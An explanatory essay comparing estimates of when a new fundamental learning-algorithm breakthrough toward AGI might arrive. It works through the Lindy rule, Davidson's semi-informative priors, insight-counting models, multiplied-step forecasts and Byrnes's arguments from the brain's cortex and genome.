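# How long until a fundamental breakthrough in learning algorithms, and how much to prepare now

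## What counts as a breakthrough, and why estimates differ so widely

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically all the cognitive work people can. Most of the field's effort goes into large language models (LLMs), neural networks that engineers first train to predict text and then train further, often by rewarding correct answers. Some researchers expect LLMs to become AGI with more computing power and steady refinement. Others think a basic idea about how machines learn is still missing, but disagree about how long it will take to find.

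Estimates range from about five years to more than a century. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, says "probably 5 to 25 years" for the next kind of AI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed an older set of forecasting models and found that one had a median of 2052 and another a median after 2100. A reader's comment under *The case for AGI by 2030* cites a survey in which the median expert gave AI an even chance of automating all human jobs by 2116. Part of the spread exists because these estimates are for different events. Byrnes's is for a new method, the models' are for very powerful AI by any method, and the survey's is for the automation of all human jobs.

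### Learning algorithms, scaling and breakthroughs

A learning algorithm is the procedure by which a system turns data or experience into new abilities, as distinct from what it has learned. A neural network's abilities are stored in its weights, the many numbers that determine how strongly each simple unit influences the next. Training starts from random weights. The computer runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Largely the same procedure can produce weights that translate French or weights that label photographs. People also gain new abilities without a change to how they learn. Byrnes points out that someone who wants to pilot a new remote-controlled robot can learn to do so within a few hours, without any redesign of the human brain.

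Developers can improve such a system without any new idea, by scaling it or tuning its details. Scaling means giving a known method more data, more weights or more compute, which is the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A fundamental breakthrough is a new idea about learning or reasoning that makes possible what more compute and more tuning of existing methods would not. The Median Group calls such ideas insights, and built a forecasting model on the assumption that AGI needs them. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* quotes the group's definition of an insight as an advance in understanding that raises capability without using more resources. Taken literally, this definition is too broad because almost any tuning trick saves some resources, so the size of the saving has to count as well.

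In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured both a trivial algorithmic change and a large one. They trained small language models with different ingredients and recorded how much compute each needed to predict text equally well. Changing the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much the model's weights are adjusted at each stage of training, made a difference of less than 5% across the three schedules they compared. They also compared the transformer, a 2017 network design that relates all the words in a passage to one another at once, with the LSTM it displaced, which reads one word at a time and carries a running memory. They estimate that, at 2017 levels of compute, an LSTM needed about 77 times as much compute as a transformer.

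The two cases also behave differently as models grow. If $C$ is compute, the part of the prediction error that training can remove fell roughly as $C^{-0.093}$ for transformers and as $C^{-0.067}$ for LSTMs. At equal error, these fitted curves imply that a hundredfold larger budget multiplies the transformer's compute advantage by about 3.6. When Gundlach and colleagues undid several later refinements to the transformer, including the schedule, the exponent barely changed. All of these networks had fewer than 30 million weights, so the factor of 77 is an extrapolation.

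Even the transformer doesn't clearly meet the definition. The compute used to train notable models was growing about 4.1 times a year, so the transformer's factor of 77 equals roughly three years of that growth. That would be on the low side for a discontinuity, which is a single advance worth many years of progress at the previous rate on some measure. Someone who believes that a large enough LSTM would have achieved the same results can reasonably call the transformer a very good improvement within a known method.

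### The candidates so far

A paradigm is a family of AI methods that share a basic learning procedure. Each idea below founded a paradigm or substantially changed one. Most of the dates come from roboticist Rodney Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* and Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*.

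- **1943 to 1960, neural networks.** McCulloch and Pitts published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943, and by 1960 researchers had settled on a form close to today's, so that a machine could classify things by adjustable weights instead of hand-written rules.
- **1980s to early 1990s, backpropagation.** Working backwards from the error at the output, this method calculates how much each weight contributed to it, and so made it practical to train networks with several layers.
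- **2010 to 2012, deep learning.** Networks with many layers, trained on large collections of labelled images, overtook the older hand-designed methods of image recognition; AlexNet's win in a 2012 competition is the usual marker.
- **2017, the transformer.** It made training on the text of the whole web worthwhile, and the first GPT followed a year later.
- **2022, reinforcement learning from human feedback.** People rated a model's answers and the ratings steered further training, which turned text predictors into usable chatbots.
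- **2024, reinforcement learning on reasoning.** OpenAI's o1 and its successors learned from automatic checkers, such as programs that test whether code runs, and became able to work through long problems step by step.

Hardly anyone accepts the whole list, because people apply different tests. One is whether the idea was new. The essay in Freethink treats the last four entries as the big breakthroughs behind LLMs but argues that none of them was a new idea, since the training objective goes back to Claude Shannon in the 1940s and the reinforcement learning to 1992. It argues that each advance opened up a source of data that nobody had used at scale before (labelled images, the web, human ratings, automatic checkers). Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* similarly argues that the pace of progress depends on training data. The programmer Bram Cohen, in *There's Only One Idea In AI*, counts only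 one idea, a way of keeping the error signal intact through many layers, which he says somebody could have published in 1995.

Another test is whether the idea closed a gap between machine learning and human learning. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six gaps, including continual learning and learning from little data, and says LLMs have made no progress on any of them. By that standard, the transformer isn't a breakthrough on the way to AGI. Saying that LLMs have made no progress is a strong claim, and it depends on what counts as progress on, say, generalization.

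The forecast depends on the test for what counts as a breakthrough. The four dates in the Freethink essay are on average four years apart, which makes the next advance look close. Astral Codex Ten uses a rule of thumb that the best guess for the remaining wait is the time since the last advance of the same size. That gives nine years for something as big as the transformer and sixteen for something as big as deep learning. The post doesn't apply the rule to the multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network that it lists at 1967, but doing so gives 59 years. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how far back the field went wrong. According to the post, Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks the first AGIs may still use deep learning but not LLMs, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else.

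### Four questions in one

"How long until the breakthrough?" bundles together four questions that people can answer separately.

1. Does AGI need a further breakthrough? Byrnes believes that it does, though he grants that he could be wrong. Astral Codex Ten leaves the matter open and argues that the date may not move much either way.
2. How many does it need? Byrnes expects one fairly simple core idea, where the list of unsolved problems has six entries.
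3. How long is the waiting time, from now until somebody makes the discovery?
4. How long is the development time, from the discovery to a system that is powerful because of it?

Four people could all think AGI needs a breakthrough and still use different durations, taken from the record or from the rule of thumb. Two could use the waits above, nine and 59 years. A third could use five years, the time from the transformer to ChatGPT. The fourth could use 30 years. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks recalls that one of his own ideas, now used in drones and mobile robots, took that long to start becoming practical.

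| | Breakthroughs needed | Wait for each | Development time | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 9 years | 5 years | 2040 |
| Ben | 1 | 59 years | 5 years | 2090 |
| Carla | 6, one after another | 9 years | 5 years | 2085 |
| Dan | 1 | 9 years | 30 years | 2065 |

Ana agrees with each of the others on three of the four questions and still differs from them by 25 to 50 years. (If Carla's six problems could all yield at the same time, each after nine years, she would be back at Ana's date, so it also matters whether one discovery has to wait for another.)

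The split explains some remarks that otherwise look confused. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has said that today's systems are far from the creativity needed to invent a game like Go, and immediately afterwards that AGI is "probably three to five years away." *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* finds the two statements incongruous. They conflict only if the missing abilities take long to find or develop. He may be wrong about how long that will take, but that is a separate question from whether something is missing.

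### Sudden discovery and sudden effect

In the history Brooks reviews, the consequences of a breakthrough come decades after the discovery, although people tend to picture the two arriving together. New research ideas, he writes, take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, sometimes much longer. Major variations then appear every six months or so, and observers mistake this for the speed of the whole process. Getting software into mass use typically takes another twenty years or more, and reshaping an economy has taken over fifty years of deployment at scale. For example, he first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich in 1987; in 2026 the leading American operator has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco.

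An important idea also may not look important when it first appears. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 8-fold at an easy accuracy target and 29-fold at a harder one that took more compute to reach. They raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse than existing ones in small tests but better in large ones. Somebody could publish such an idea and have it ignored until another group tested it with enough compute.

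The next delay could be shorter. Astral Codex Ten argues that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that the data centres now exist, so a laboratory willing to bet on a new method could give it enormous amounts of compute almost at once. Byrnes goes much further. He expects zero to two years between the point where the new paradigm seems irrelevant to AGI and the arrival of AI that far exceeds people in essentially every field. But this period leaves out what he thinks is most of the work, getting the method to the point where it looks relevant at all, which could take many years after the original idea. It also ends once such a system exists, whereas Brooks's longest period runs until the economy has changed. The two men therefore disagree by less than their figures of two and fifty years suggest.

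A commenter on Byrnes's essay disputes the short interval. The commenter argues that somebody will have a weaker and more wasteful version of a new method before anyone has the efficient one. Companies would run the early version on huge clusters, probably in combination with LLMs, and get useful work out of it well before it surpassed people. That would make the transition longer and visible.

How visible a breakthrough is determines the warning time, which is the time between the first widely accepted sign that a new method leads to AGI and the arrival of AGI. Warning time matters because preparations have a lead time, the time that a safety technique or an institution needs before it works. If a technique takes ten years to develop and the warning time is two years, people have to start at least eight years before there is any agreed sign that they need it, even if the discovery is thirty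 years away.

### Which evidence bears on which question

Probability models estimate the waiting time from the spacing of past advances, so their results depend on which advances their builders chose to include. The human brain is good evidence that a more efficient way of learning is possible and some evidence of how many ideas it takes, but little evidence of when the breakthrough will come. The history of technology is most useful for estimating how long development takes and how often a single advance jumps far ahead of the trend. Experiments on algorithms measure how large past breakthroughs were and how much they owed to compute. One contributor to Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter, writing in a personal capacity, suspects that better data accounts for much of what researchers credit to algorithms. Current AI systems are mainly evidence about whether AGI needs a breakthrough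 at all, since every ability they gain through scaling removes one reason to think it does. Expert forecasts cover all four questions but usually combine them into one date, which makes it hard to see which question two experts disagree about.

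## Probability models of the waiting time

There is little evidence for estimating the waiting time beyond a handful of past advances, their dates, and the fact that nobody has built AGI yet. A probability model combines this evidence with an assumption about how discoveries arrive to give the chance of a breakthrough in each future year. Most of the models below are versions of one formula, although they look quite different, and they differ mainly in the numbers that go into it.

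### The Lindy rule

The simplest model needs only the time since the last comparable advance. Call that time $a$, in years. Under the Lindy rule, the probability that the wait $T$ for the next one is longer than $t$ years is

$$P(T>t)=\frac{a}{a+t}$$

The rule follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the gap between two advances. Let $f$ be the share of the gap that has already passed, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The whole gap is then $a/f$ years long, and the remaining part is $a(1-f)/f$. This is longer than $t$ exactly when $f$ is smaller than $a/(a+t)$, which has probability $a/(a+t)$.

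Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used the rule in May 2026 to argue against people who think AGI is far off because it needs a new paradigm. His waits of nine years for a breakthrough as big as the transformer and sixteen for one as big as deep learning are the rule's medians. He then points out that the 25% mark comes much sooner than half the median, at a third of $a$, which is three years for the first and about five for the second. Someone who is sure that LLMs are a dead end should therefore allow a 25% chance that the replacement arrives by about 2030, roughly when people who believe in LLMs expect AGI.

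Alexander doesn't give the other end of the distribution. The 90th percentile is nine times $a$.

| Chance that the advance has come | As big as the transformer ($a=9$) | As big as deep learning ($a=16$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 2 years |
| 25% | 3 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 144 years |

This rule gives both ends of the range that people argue about, so readers can apply it correctly and still quote either three years or 144, depending on whether they expect AGI soon. The average wait is infinite because the distribution has such a heavy tail, so only the percentiles are meaningful.

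In Alexander's list of landmarks, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 is followed by modern deep learning in 2010. In 1976, nine years into that gap, the rule would have given an even chance of a comparable advance by 1985, and about a 21% chance of a wait as long as the real one, 34 years. In 2009 it would have given deep learning a 2% chance of arriving the next year. Neither result refutes the rule, since it is supposed to be right on average over randomly chosen moments. But people ask about the next breakthrough during booms, when several advances have just happened, rather than at random moments, and the rule accounts for that only through $a$.

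Setting $a$ to nine years also requires a judgment about which advances are large enough to count. If the reasoning models of 2024 count, $a$ is two years and so is the median wait.

### Waiting for something that has never happened

The Lindy rule counts from an earlier advance, and AGI has no predecessor. To forecast AGI, Tom Davidson started from Pierre-Simon Laplace's formula for the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He treated each year of AI research as a trial that either produces AGI or doesn't, with the same unknown chance of success each time. If every chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the outset, the probability of success on the next trial after $n$ failures is $1/(n+2)$.

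Counting from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field, 64 years had passed without AGI by 2020. The formula therefore gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in the following year and a 20% chance by 2036. But in 1956 the same formula would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year and 91% within ten. Those probabilities are too high for an ambitious research project, and starting from them makes the 2020 estimate too high as well.

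Davidson's repair is to make the starting point adjustable. The first-trial probability, $1/N$, is the chance of success in the first year, before there is any record of failure. The number of virtual successes, $v$, sets how firmly one holds that opinion. It works as if one had already seen $v$ successes in imaginary earlier trials. After $n$ real failures, the chance on the next trial is

$$\frac{1}{N+n/v}$$

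Suppose the starting chance is 1/100 and fifty years pass without success. With one virtual success, the estimate falls to 1/150. With a tenth of a virtual success it falls to 1/600, and with ten it falls only to 1/105. Davidson thinks the first of these updates is the most reasonable and uses one virtual success for most of the report. He calls the result a semi-informative prior, a starting estimate that uses a little common sense about research and no detailed knowledge of AI.

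With one virtual success, the chance that the wait exceeds $t$ years is $A/(A+t)$, where $A=N+n-1$. This is the Lindy rule, except that Davidson adds about $N$ years to the time that has actually passed, to represent how hard the problem looked before anybody tried it. His central value for the first-trial probability is 1/300, so $A$ and the median wait are both 363 years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%.

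Almost everything therefore depends on the 1/300. Davidson took it from four groups of comparable cases:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build.** He lists eleven that succeeded, with a median time of 75 years. Allowing for the fact that a list of successes leaves out the failures, his conservative estimate is 1/300 and his optimistic one 1/50.
- **Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020.** There were perhaps ten, and he expected fewer than one of them within ten years, so each should get less than about 1/100 a year.
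- **Technologies that changed the nature of work and society.** If there have been two in history, the chance of AGI in a given year should be below about 1/130.
- **Well-known mathematical conjectures.** About one in 170 open ones falls each year. These are the best data of the four and, in his opinion, the least relevant.

He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person's figures could differ from his by a factor of three or more. His preferred range is 1/1000 to 1/100, which puts the chance by 2036 between 1.5% and 9%.

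Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far, or in the compute behind the largest AI system, as Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains. Researchers and compute were both growing fast, so many more trials fit into the years before 2036. The central estimate for AGI by 2036 therefore rises from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researchers and 15% with compute. (The guide gives 4% as the first-trial probability, but it is the chance by 2036 that follows from that probability.) Davidson averaged over these versions and gave a tenth of the initial weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible. His overall estimates are 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

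The most useful result in Davidson's framework is that AI researchers' failure to deliver the human-level machines they have promised since the 1950s is only a weak reason to expect a long wait, though people often call it a strong one. Someone who put the chance of AGI at 1/300 a year in 1956 should have lowered it only to 1/364 by 2020. Anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have thought in 1956 that it would take hundreds or thousands of years, and needs a separate argument for that.

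The framework deliberately ignores nearly everything else. Davidson describes his forecaster as someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard only once a year how many researchers and how much compute there were, and that AGI hadn't arrived. The forecaster therefore doesn't know what AI systems can do. In 2021, Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems then were nowhere near AGI. AI has improved so much since that the omission may now make the figures too low.

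The forecast is also for AGI by any route. AGI could come without the missing idea if scaling is enough, or decades after it if the idea takes that long to develop. The 8% can therefore serve only as a rough estimate of the waiting time for a breakthrough, and only for people who think a breakthrough is the main obstacle to AGI.

### Counting insights

The Median Group's model is closer to the question because the group tried to count the new ideas themselves. In 2018, the group published a list of the insights behind current AI, which according to *More Insight Timelines* goes back as far as Han dynasty China. Epoch AI's review of such models says the group based its forecast on discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM and fitted a straight line to the number accumulated since 1945, which gives a steady rate of discovery. The user guesses what share of the necessary insights people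 have already found, and the model calculates how long the rest will take.

The forecast depends almost entirely on the guessed share of necessary discoveries that researchers have already made. Assuming a steady rate of discovery over the 81 years from 1945 to 2026, the remainder would take nine more years if they have made 90% of them, 81 if they have made half, and more than 700 if they have made a tenth. Nobody can observe this share, because nobody knows how many discoveries are needed.

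Users who don't want to name a share can enter a probability distribution instead. If every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the calculation is the same as the derivation of the Lindy rule above, with $a$ equal to the length of the record. Starting in 2018, that would give about a 53% chance of completing the list by 2100. Epoch AI reports much lower probabilities: 4% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. (Epoch AI interpolated some of the values in its table.) The 15% figure implies a distribution that puts about 85% probability on the field having found less than half of what AGI needs. That is a very pessimistic starting point, and the dates of past insights don't support it.

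Epoch AI notes that the straight line could be wrong in either direction. It is too optimistic if the easy insights were found first, and too pessimistic if more researchers make discoveries faster. When Epoch AI's staff weighted five models by how much they trusted each, the insights model got 3% and Davidson's got 28%. The low weight seems fair, because the insights model's output is mostly an assumption. The idea of counting insights is better than the result, and a smaller count makes it easier to see what conclusions such a record can support.

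### An illustration with four breakthroughs

We assume that there have been four fundamental breakthroughs in the 70 years since 1956, say neural networks, backpropagation, deep learning and the transformer. We also assume that they arrive at random, at a constant but unknown average rate. Before looking at the record, we treat rates of one per decade, one per century and one per millennium as equally plausible. These numbers are only illustrative, and a different list of breakthroughs would change them.

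The record then makes some rates much more credible than others. Averaging over all of them, weighted by how well each fits four events in 70 years, gives

$$P(T>t)=\left(\frac{70}{70+t}\right)^4$$

The exponent is the number of breakthroughs in the record. The Lindy rule has an exponent of 1 because it uses a single gap, and the Median Group's output behaves as if the exponent were about 0.2. A larger exponent means a thinner tail. Someone who has seen four breakthroughs in 70 years has good reason to doubt that the next will take 500 years, and much more reason than someone who has seen only one.

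If AGI needs one more breakthrough, the median wait is 13 years, with a 10% chance that it takes less than 2 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 55. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, one after another, the median wait for all three is 51 years, with a 10% chance that they take less than 18 years and a 10% chance that they take more than 140.

The calculations so far measure time in calendar years, but discoveries depend on people's work, and far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson ran into the same difficulty when he considered starting his count in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always wanted to automate their work. If every year since then counts equally, the thousands of years without success reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 to 0.2%. When he weighted each year by the world's population instead, the chance went back up to 2.9%.

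We can repeat the calculation using research effort instead of calendar time. If effort has grown continuously at 10% a year, the past 70 years contain only about as much work as ten years at today's level. If that growth continues and each unit of work has the same chance of producing a breakthrough, the estimated waits become much shorter.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
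| One more breakthrough, counted in years | 2 years | 13 years | 55 years |
| Three more, counted in years | 18 years | 51 years | 140 years |
| One more, counted in effort | 3 months | just under 2 years | 6 years |
| Three more, counted in effort | 2 years | 5.5 years | 11 years |

The same four events give a median wait of two years if time is measured by research effort, or thirteen if it is measured by the calendar. If three more breakthroughs are needed, the figures are 5.5 and 51 years. Measuring by effort also removes the long tail, because exponentially growing effort completes even a very large amount of work within a few decades.

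### Harder problems and larger fields

The effort clock assumes that a year of a researcher's work is worth as much now as it was in 1960. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors tested a similar assumption in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. In the cases they examined, including computer chips and crop yields, research effort had risen a great deal while productivity had fallen sharply. Chip makers kept up their steady pace of improvement only by employing many more researchers.

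If AI breakthroughs get harder as fast as effort grows, the estimates based on calendar time apply again, 13 years for one breakthrough and 51 for three. But Bloom and co-authors measured steady improvement within established technologies, and a new learning method is a different kind of advance. New paradigms could become harder to find faster than that, or more slowly, since a new approach may open up a fresh supply of easy problems.

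If the chance of a breakthrough depended on effort alone, and effort had grown at 10% a year, less than 3% of all the work since 1956 would have taken place before 1990. Yet two of the illustration's four breakthroughs came in that period. Under those assumptions, the probability of two or more coming that early is about 1 in 250. Either the problems got harder, or the early researchers were extraordinarily lucky, or the list underrates recent work. The last is quite possible. The Freethink essay's four advances all came after 2010, and someone who prefers that list will find the effort clock much more believable.

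Alexander thinks that harder problems and growing fields usually offset each other, so the time between advances stays about the same. The findings on chips fit that quite well. But he says advances will come faster in AI, because its workforce has grown faster than that of any other science and AIs will soon add to it, and he concludes that the Lindy rule is "a useful upper bound." This conclusion goes further than the evidence. It assumes that research effort in AI will grow faster than the problems get harder, though by his own account the two usually offset each other. It also counts all the new researchers, when most of them work on LLMs and only those looking for alternatives shorten the wait for one.

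He argues that the leading laboratories won't look very hard for a new paradigm, because they have no reason to risk money on one while more scale still brings better results. Once scaling stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while they try out the proposals they already have, and then progress will continue from where it stopped. Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about how hard the laboratories are looking. One thought that companies racing each other to AGI must already be working on every available approach. Another answered that a model that keeps learning after its release isn't worth much to a company that replaces its models every couple of months, and that this would change if scaling began to stall.

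The second half is more doubtful. A stall would free a great deal of money and talent for the search, but "a few months" is plausible only if one of the existing proposals works. In that case somebody has already made the discovery, and the waiting time is zero. If none of them works, the laboratories need a new idea, and Alexander's own rule gives a median wait of nine years for that. Ten times the effort would cut this to about one year only if discoveries come in proportion to effort, and the work on research productivity casts doubt on that assumption. Testing the proposals may also be slow if the right method shows its advantage only in large, expensive trials.

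His remaining claim is that the development time will be short because the data centres already exist. This is convincing for a method that mainly needs more calculation, but less so for one that learns the way people do. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) argues that such a system might be slow to train on any hardware. People learn most skills by trying something, seeing what happens and trying again, and skilled work takes them 20 to 30 years of this. A computer that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for a soufflé to bake before it can improve the next one. Good simulations, or many copies that share what they learn, would get round part of the problem, but these are further inventions that the existing data centres don't supply.

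### Multiplying the steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered an Open Philanthropy contest on the probability of AGI by 2043. They defined AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour. They split the event into ten steps, rather than fitting a formula to past dates, and estimated the probability of each step given that the earlier ones had succeeded. The first step, which is the relevant one here, is the invention of all the fundamental algorithms that AGI needs, and they gave it a probability of 60%.

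Allyn-Feuer and Sanders present the 60% as a judgement rather than a calculation. They support it by pointing to the transformer and another important type of network, both invented within about a decade after researchers began training networks on graphics chips, and to the twenty years that remained. They also cite evidence against it, starting with tasks that proved harder than they looked. After more than ten years, a project to simulate a worm with 302 neurons couldn't make it crawl or eat. Robots still struggled to walk with the skill of an ant, and driverless cars and automated radiology were years behind their promised dates. They also thought it a bad sign that nobody could say what was missing, or whether it was one thing or several. Some of this evidence from 2023 is out of date, since driverless taxis now operate in San Francisco, and they had said that commercial success for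 self-driving within the decade wouldn't surprise them.

Their 60% is surprisingly close to Alexander's figures. Applied from 2026, the Lindy rule gives a 65% chance by 2043 of an advance as big as the transformer and 52% for one as big as deep learning. The agreement doesn't prove much, since the 60% is the chance of finding everything that is missing, while Alexander's figures are for a single advance. But it does show that someone can be pessimistic about AGI by 2043 without being pessimistic about the algorithms.

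The low overall probability comes from the other nine steps, which include 40% for a way to train AI faster than people learn, 16% for low enough running costs, 60% for cheap and capable robots, 46% for enough chips and power, and 70% each for avoiding derailment by regulation and by war. Multiplying all ten probabilities gives 0.4%.

A common objection is that any long enough chain of this kind gives a probability near zero. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, and a forecaster can lower the result further just by splitting one step into two. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raise this objection themselves and reply that their steps are general enough to cover different routes to AGI, and that their estimates really are conditional. For example, they assume that a world on course for AGI builds chip factories much faster than today's world does and has a higher risk of war.

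That answers part of the objection, but it's very hard to carry out in practice, because the steps all depend on how early the algorithms arrive. Suppose the algorithms are equally likely to come in 2028 or in 2041. In the early case, each of five later steps has an 80% chance of being complete by 2043, and in the late case 20%. A forecaster with an average date in mind gives each step 50%, and the five together come to 3%. The right answer is 16%, nearly all of it from the early case. To get 16% by multiplying, the forecaster would have to raise the estimate for each successive step, because each success makes it more likely that the algorithms came early. Few people can do that reliably by intuition ten times in a row.

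This doesn't change the 60%, which is the first probability in the chain and isn't a product of others. But some people estimate the waiting time by listing the missing abilities, guessing a date for each and multiplying the chances. Their product will be much too low if one idea turns out to supply several of those abilities at once.

### How little the models can learn

These models hardly improve as time passes, which is a weakness in a forecasting model. In the illustration with four breakthroughs, ten more years without one would raise the median wait from 13 years to 15. If a fifth breakthrough came tomorrow, the median wait for the next would be about 10 years. In the next decade, probably only a rapid run of breakthroughs would convince someone who believes in the calendar clock that the effort clock was right, and by then the forecast would be of little use.

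The models date each breakthrough to the year of its discovery, but people recognize it as a breakthrough only later. A forecaster listing the fundamental advances in AI in 2018 might well have left out the transformer, which was then a year old and known mainly as a better way to translate text. The next breakthrough may likewise have been published already. If so, the true waiting time is zero and only development time remains, which none of these formulas describes.

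The largest unknown is how many breakthroughs remain. In the illustration, the median wait is 13 years if one idea is missing and 51 years if three are, and the dates of past discoveries provide no evidence about which count is right.

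## Arguments from the brain and from the structure of intelligence

The human brain gives some indication of how many ideas AI still lacks. It learns languages, trades and sciences, so a procedure that can do this exists, and biologists know roughly how long its instructions can be. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, concludes that AGI needs one fairly simple, undiscovered algorithm, and that the world will get at most about two years' warning. He has good evidence that such an algorithm exists, but the two-year limit depends on several further assumptions, most of which other researchers reject.

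### The cortex, the genome and the chimpanzee

The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, carries out much of perception, language and planning. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings, as an artificial neural network does. If he is right, evolution produced a single way of learning rather than separate circuits for vision and grammar, and each region specialises according to the signals it receives. In people who have been blind since birth, for example, the visual cortex helps with reading Braille.

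In an earlier post, *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes listed four kinds of evidence for learning from scratch: general considerations about how the brain works, data from newborns, the similarity of the units across the cortex, and a type of wiring that seems to scramble signals at random. A region that receives scrambled signals can't rely on built-in knowledge of what they mean, so it has to learn their meaning. He isn't sure whether most neuroscientists share his view.

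The size of the genome supports the same conclusion. Human DNA has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, which comes to about 750 megabytes. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, and storing even one bit for each would take more than ten thousand times that space. The genome is therefore too small to contain what an adult knows, so it can only contain a procedure for learning it, along with some instincts.

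A procedure of 750 megabytes could still be complicated, though. The core of a program that trains a language model fits into a few hundred lines of code, so the brain's procedure could be thousands of times longer and still fit into the genome. It could also be hard to find despite its small size. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that evolution has probably compressed the relevant DNA tightly, and well-compressed data looks like noise. Byrnes replied that he doesn't expect anyone to reach AGI by studying DNA, and that genome size isn't his strongest argument. He puts more weight on the uniformity of the cortex.

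He also points out that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and that people went on to invent farming, science and rockets without further redesign of the brain. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already answered this kind of argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so a small change could improve that ability enormously. AI developers aim at useful abilities from the start, so they are less likely to leave such an easy improvement unused.

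The step from chimpanzee to human also came at the end of a very long development. Animals had had nervous systems for more than 500 million years when the two lines split, six or seven million years ago, so about 99% of the history of nervous systems had passed. That fits Byrnes's belief that most of the work comes before a new method looks impressive, but it gives no reason to expect people to do that work quickly.

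### One idea or twenty

Byrnes expects a "simple(ish) core of intelligence." Another commenter thinks the same facts allow for about twenty separate innovations, a number chosen only for illustration. On this view, evolution makes small changes that have to be useful straight away, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many improvements that each helped on their own. Researchers who had found a few of them might build an AGI that was extremely expensive to run, or no more capable than an unskilled worker, and then need a long time to find the rest.

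Someone else answered that researchers needn't find the parts in the order evolution added them. A person who copies a modern steam engine may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place, even though engineers developed it through a series of cruder engines that all worked. So a method with many parts could still arrive suddenly. The wait would still be long, because somebody has to find every part. For twenty more breakthroughs, one after another, the same calculation as in the illustration with four gives a median of about 375 years if discoveries come at a constant rate per year, and between 18 and 19 years if they come in proportion to research effort that grows at 10% a year.

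The cortex is only part of the brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, which supplies innate drives. The essay suggests that evolution built in many specific training signals, which determine what the learning subsystem becomes good at. If so, someone who had worked out how the cortex learns would still be missing those signals.

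Byrnes thinks a builder could leave most of this out. AGI doesn't need the circuit that contracts the right muscles for vomiting, for example. He doesn't expect anyone to understand the whole brain until after superintelligence (AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field). In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*, he compares the knowledge a builder needs to knowing how to train an image-recognition network, which engineers can do without knowing what each connection in the finished network does.

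Some readers doubted that the cortex still holds any major secrets. One quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who has written that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex." The same reader noted that several other network designs now perform about as well as the transformer but not much better, and took this as a sign that most of the gains come from scaling. Another reader, who had built models of the basal ganglia, thought LLMs were more likely to be missing a function of the deeper brain regions than one of the cortex, and expected AGI to be an LLM with extra components. Neuroscientists don't agree on what the cortex computes, so nobody can use it to rule these positions out.

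### From an algorithm to two years' warning

Byrnes expects the new method to need very little compute. He guesses that a single consumer graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch and run it at human speed, and that the training would take a thousandth of the compute used for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, so this would be about $2\times10^{22}$. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, the chips common in AI data centres, for a couple of weeks. At full speed that comes to a little over half of his figure, so his numbers are roughly consistent. But he bases them on his opinions about what the brain computes, which he doesn't defend in the essay. A commenter's rough estimate for all the calculation in a human lifetime is $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP, about fifteen times what Byrnes allows for training.

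Once the method does anything impressive that LLMs can't do, he expects reaching superintelligence to take between 0 and 30 person-years (fifteen people working for two years) of further work. By his account, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which LLM research leads to superintelligence, involves millions of person-years of work for the corresponding stage.

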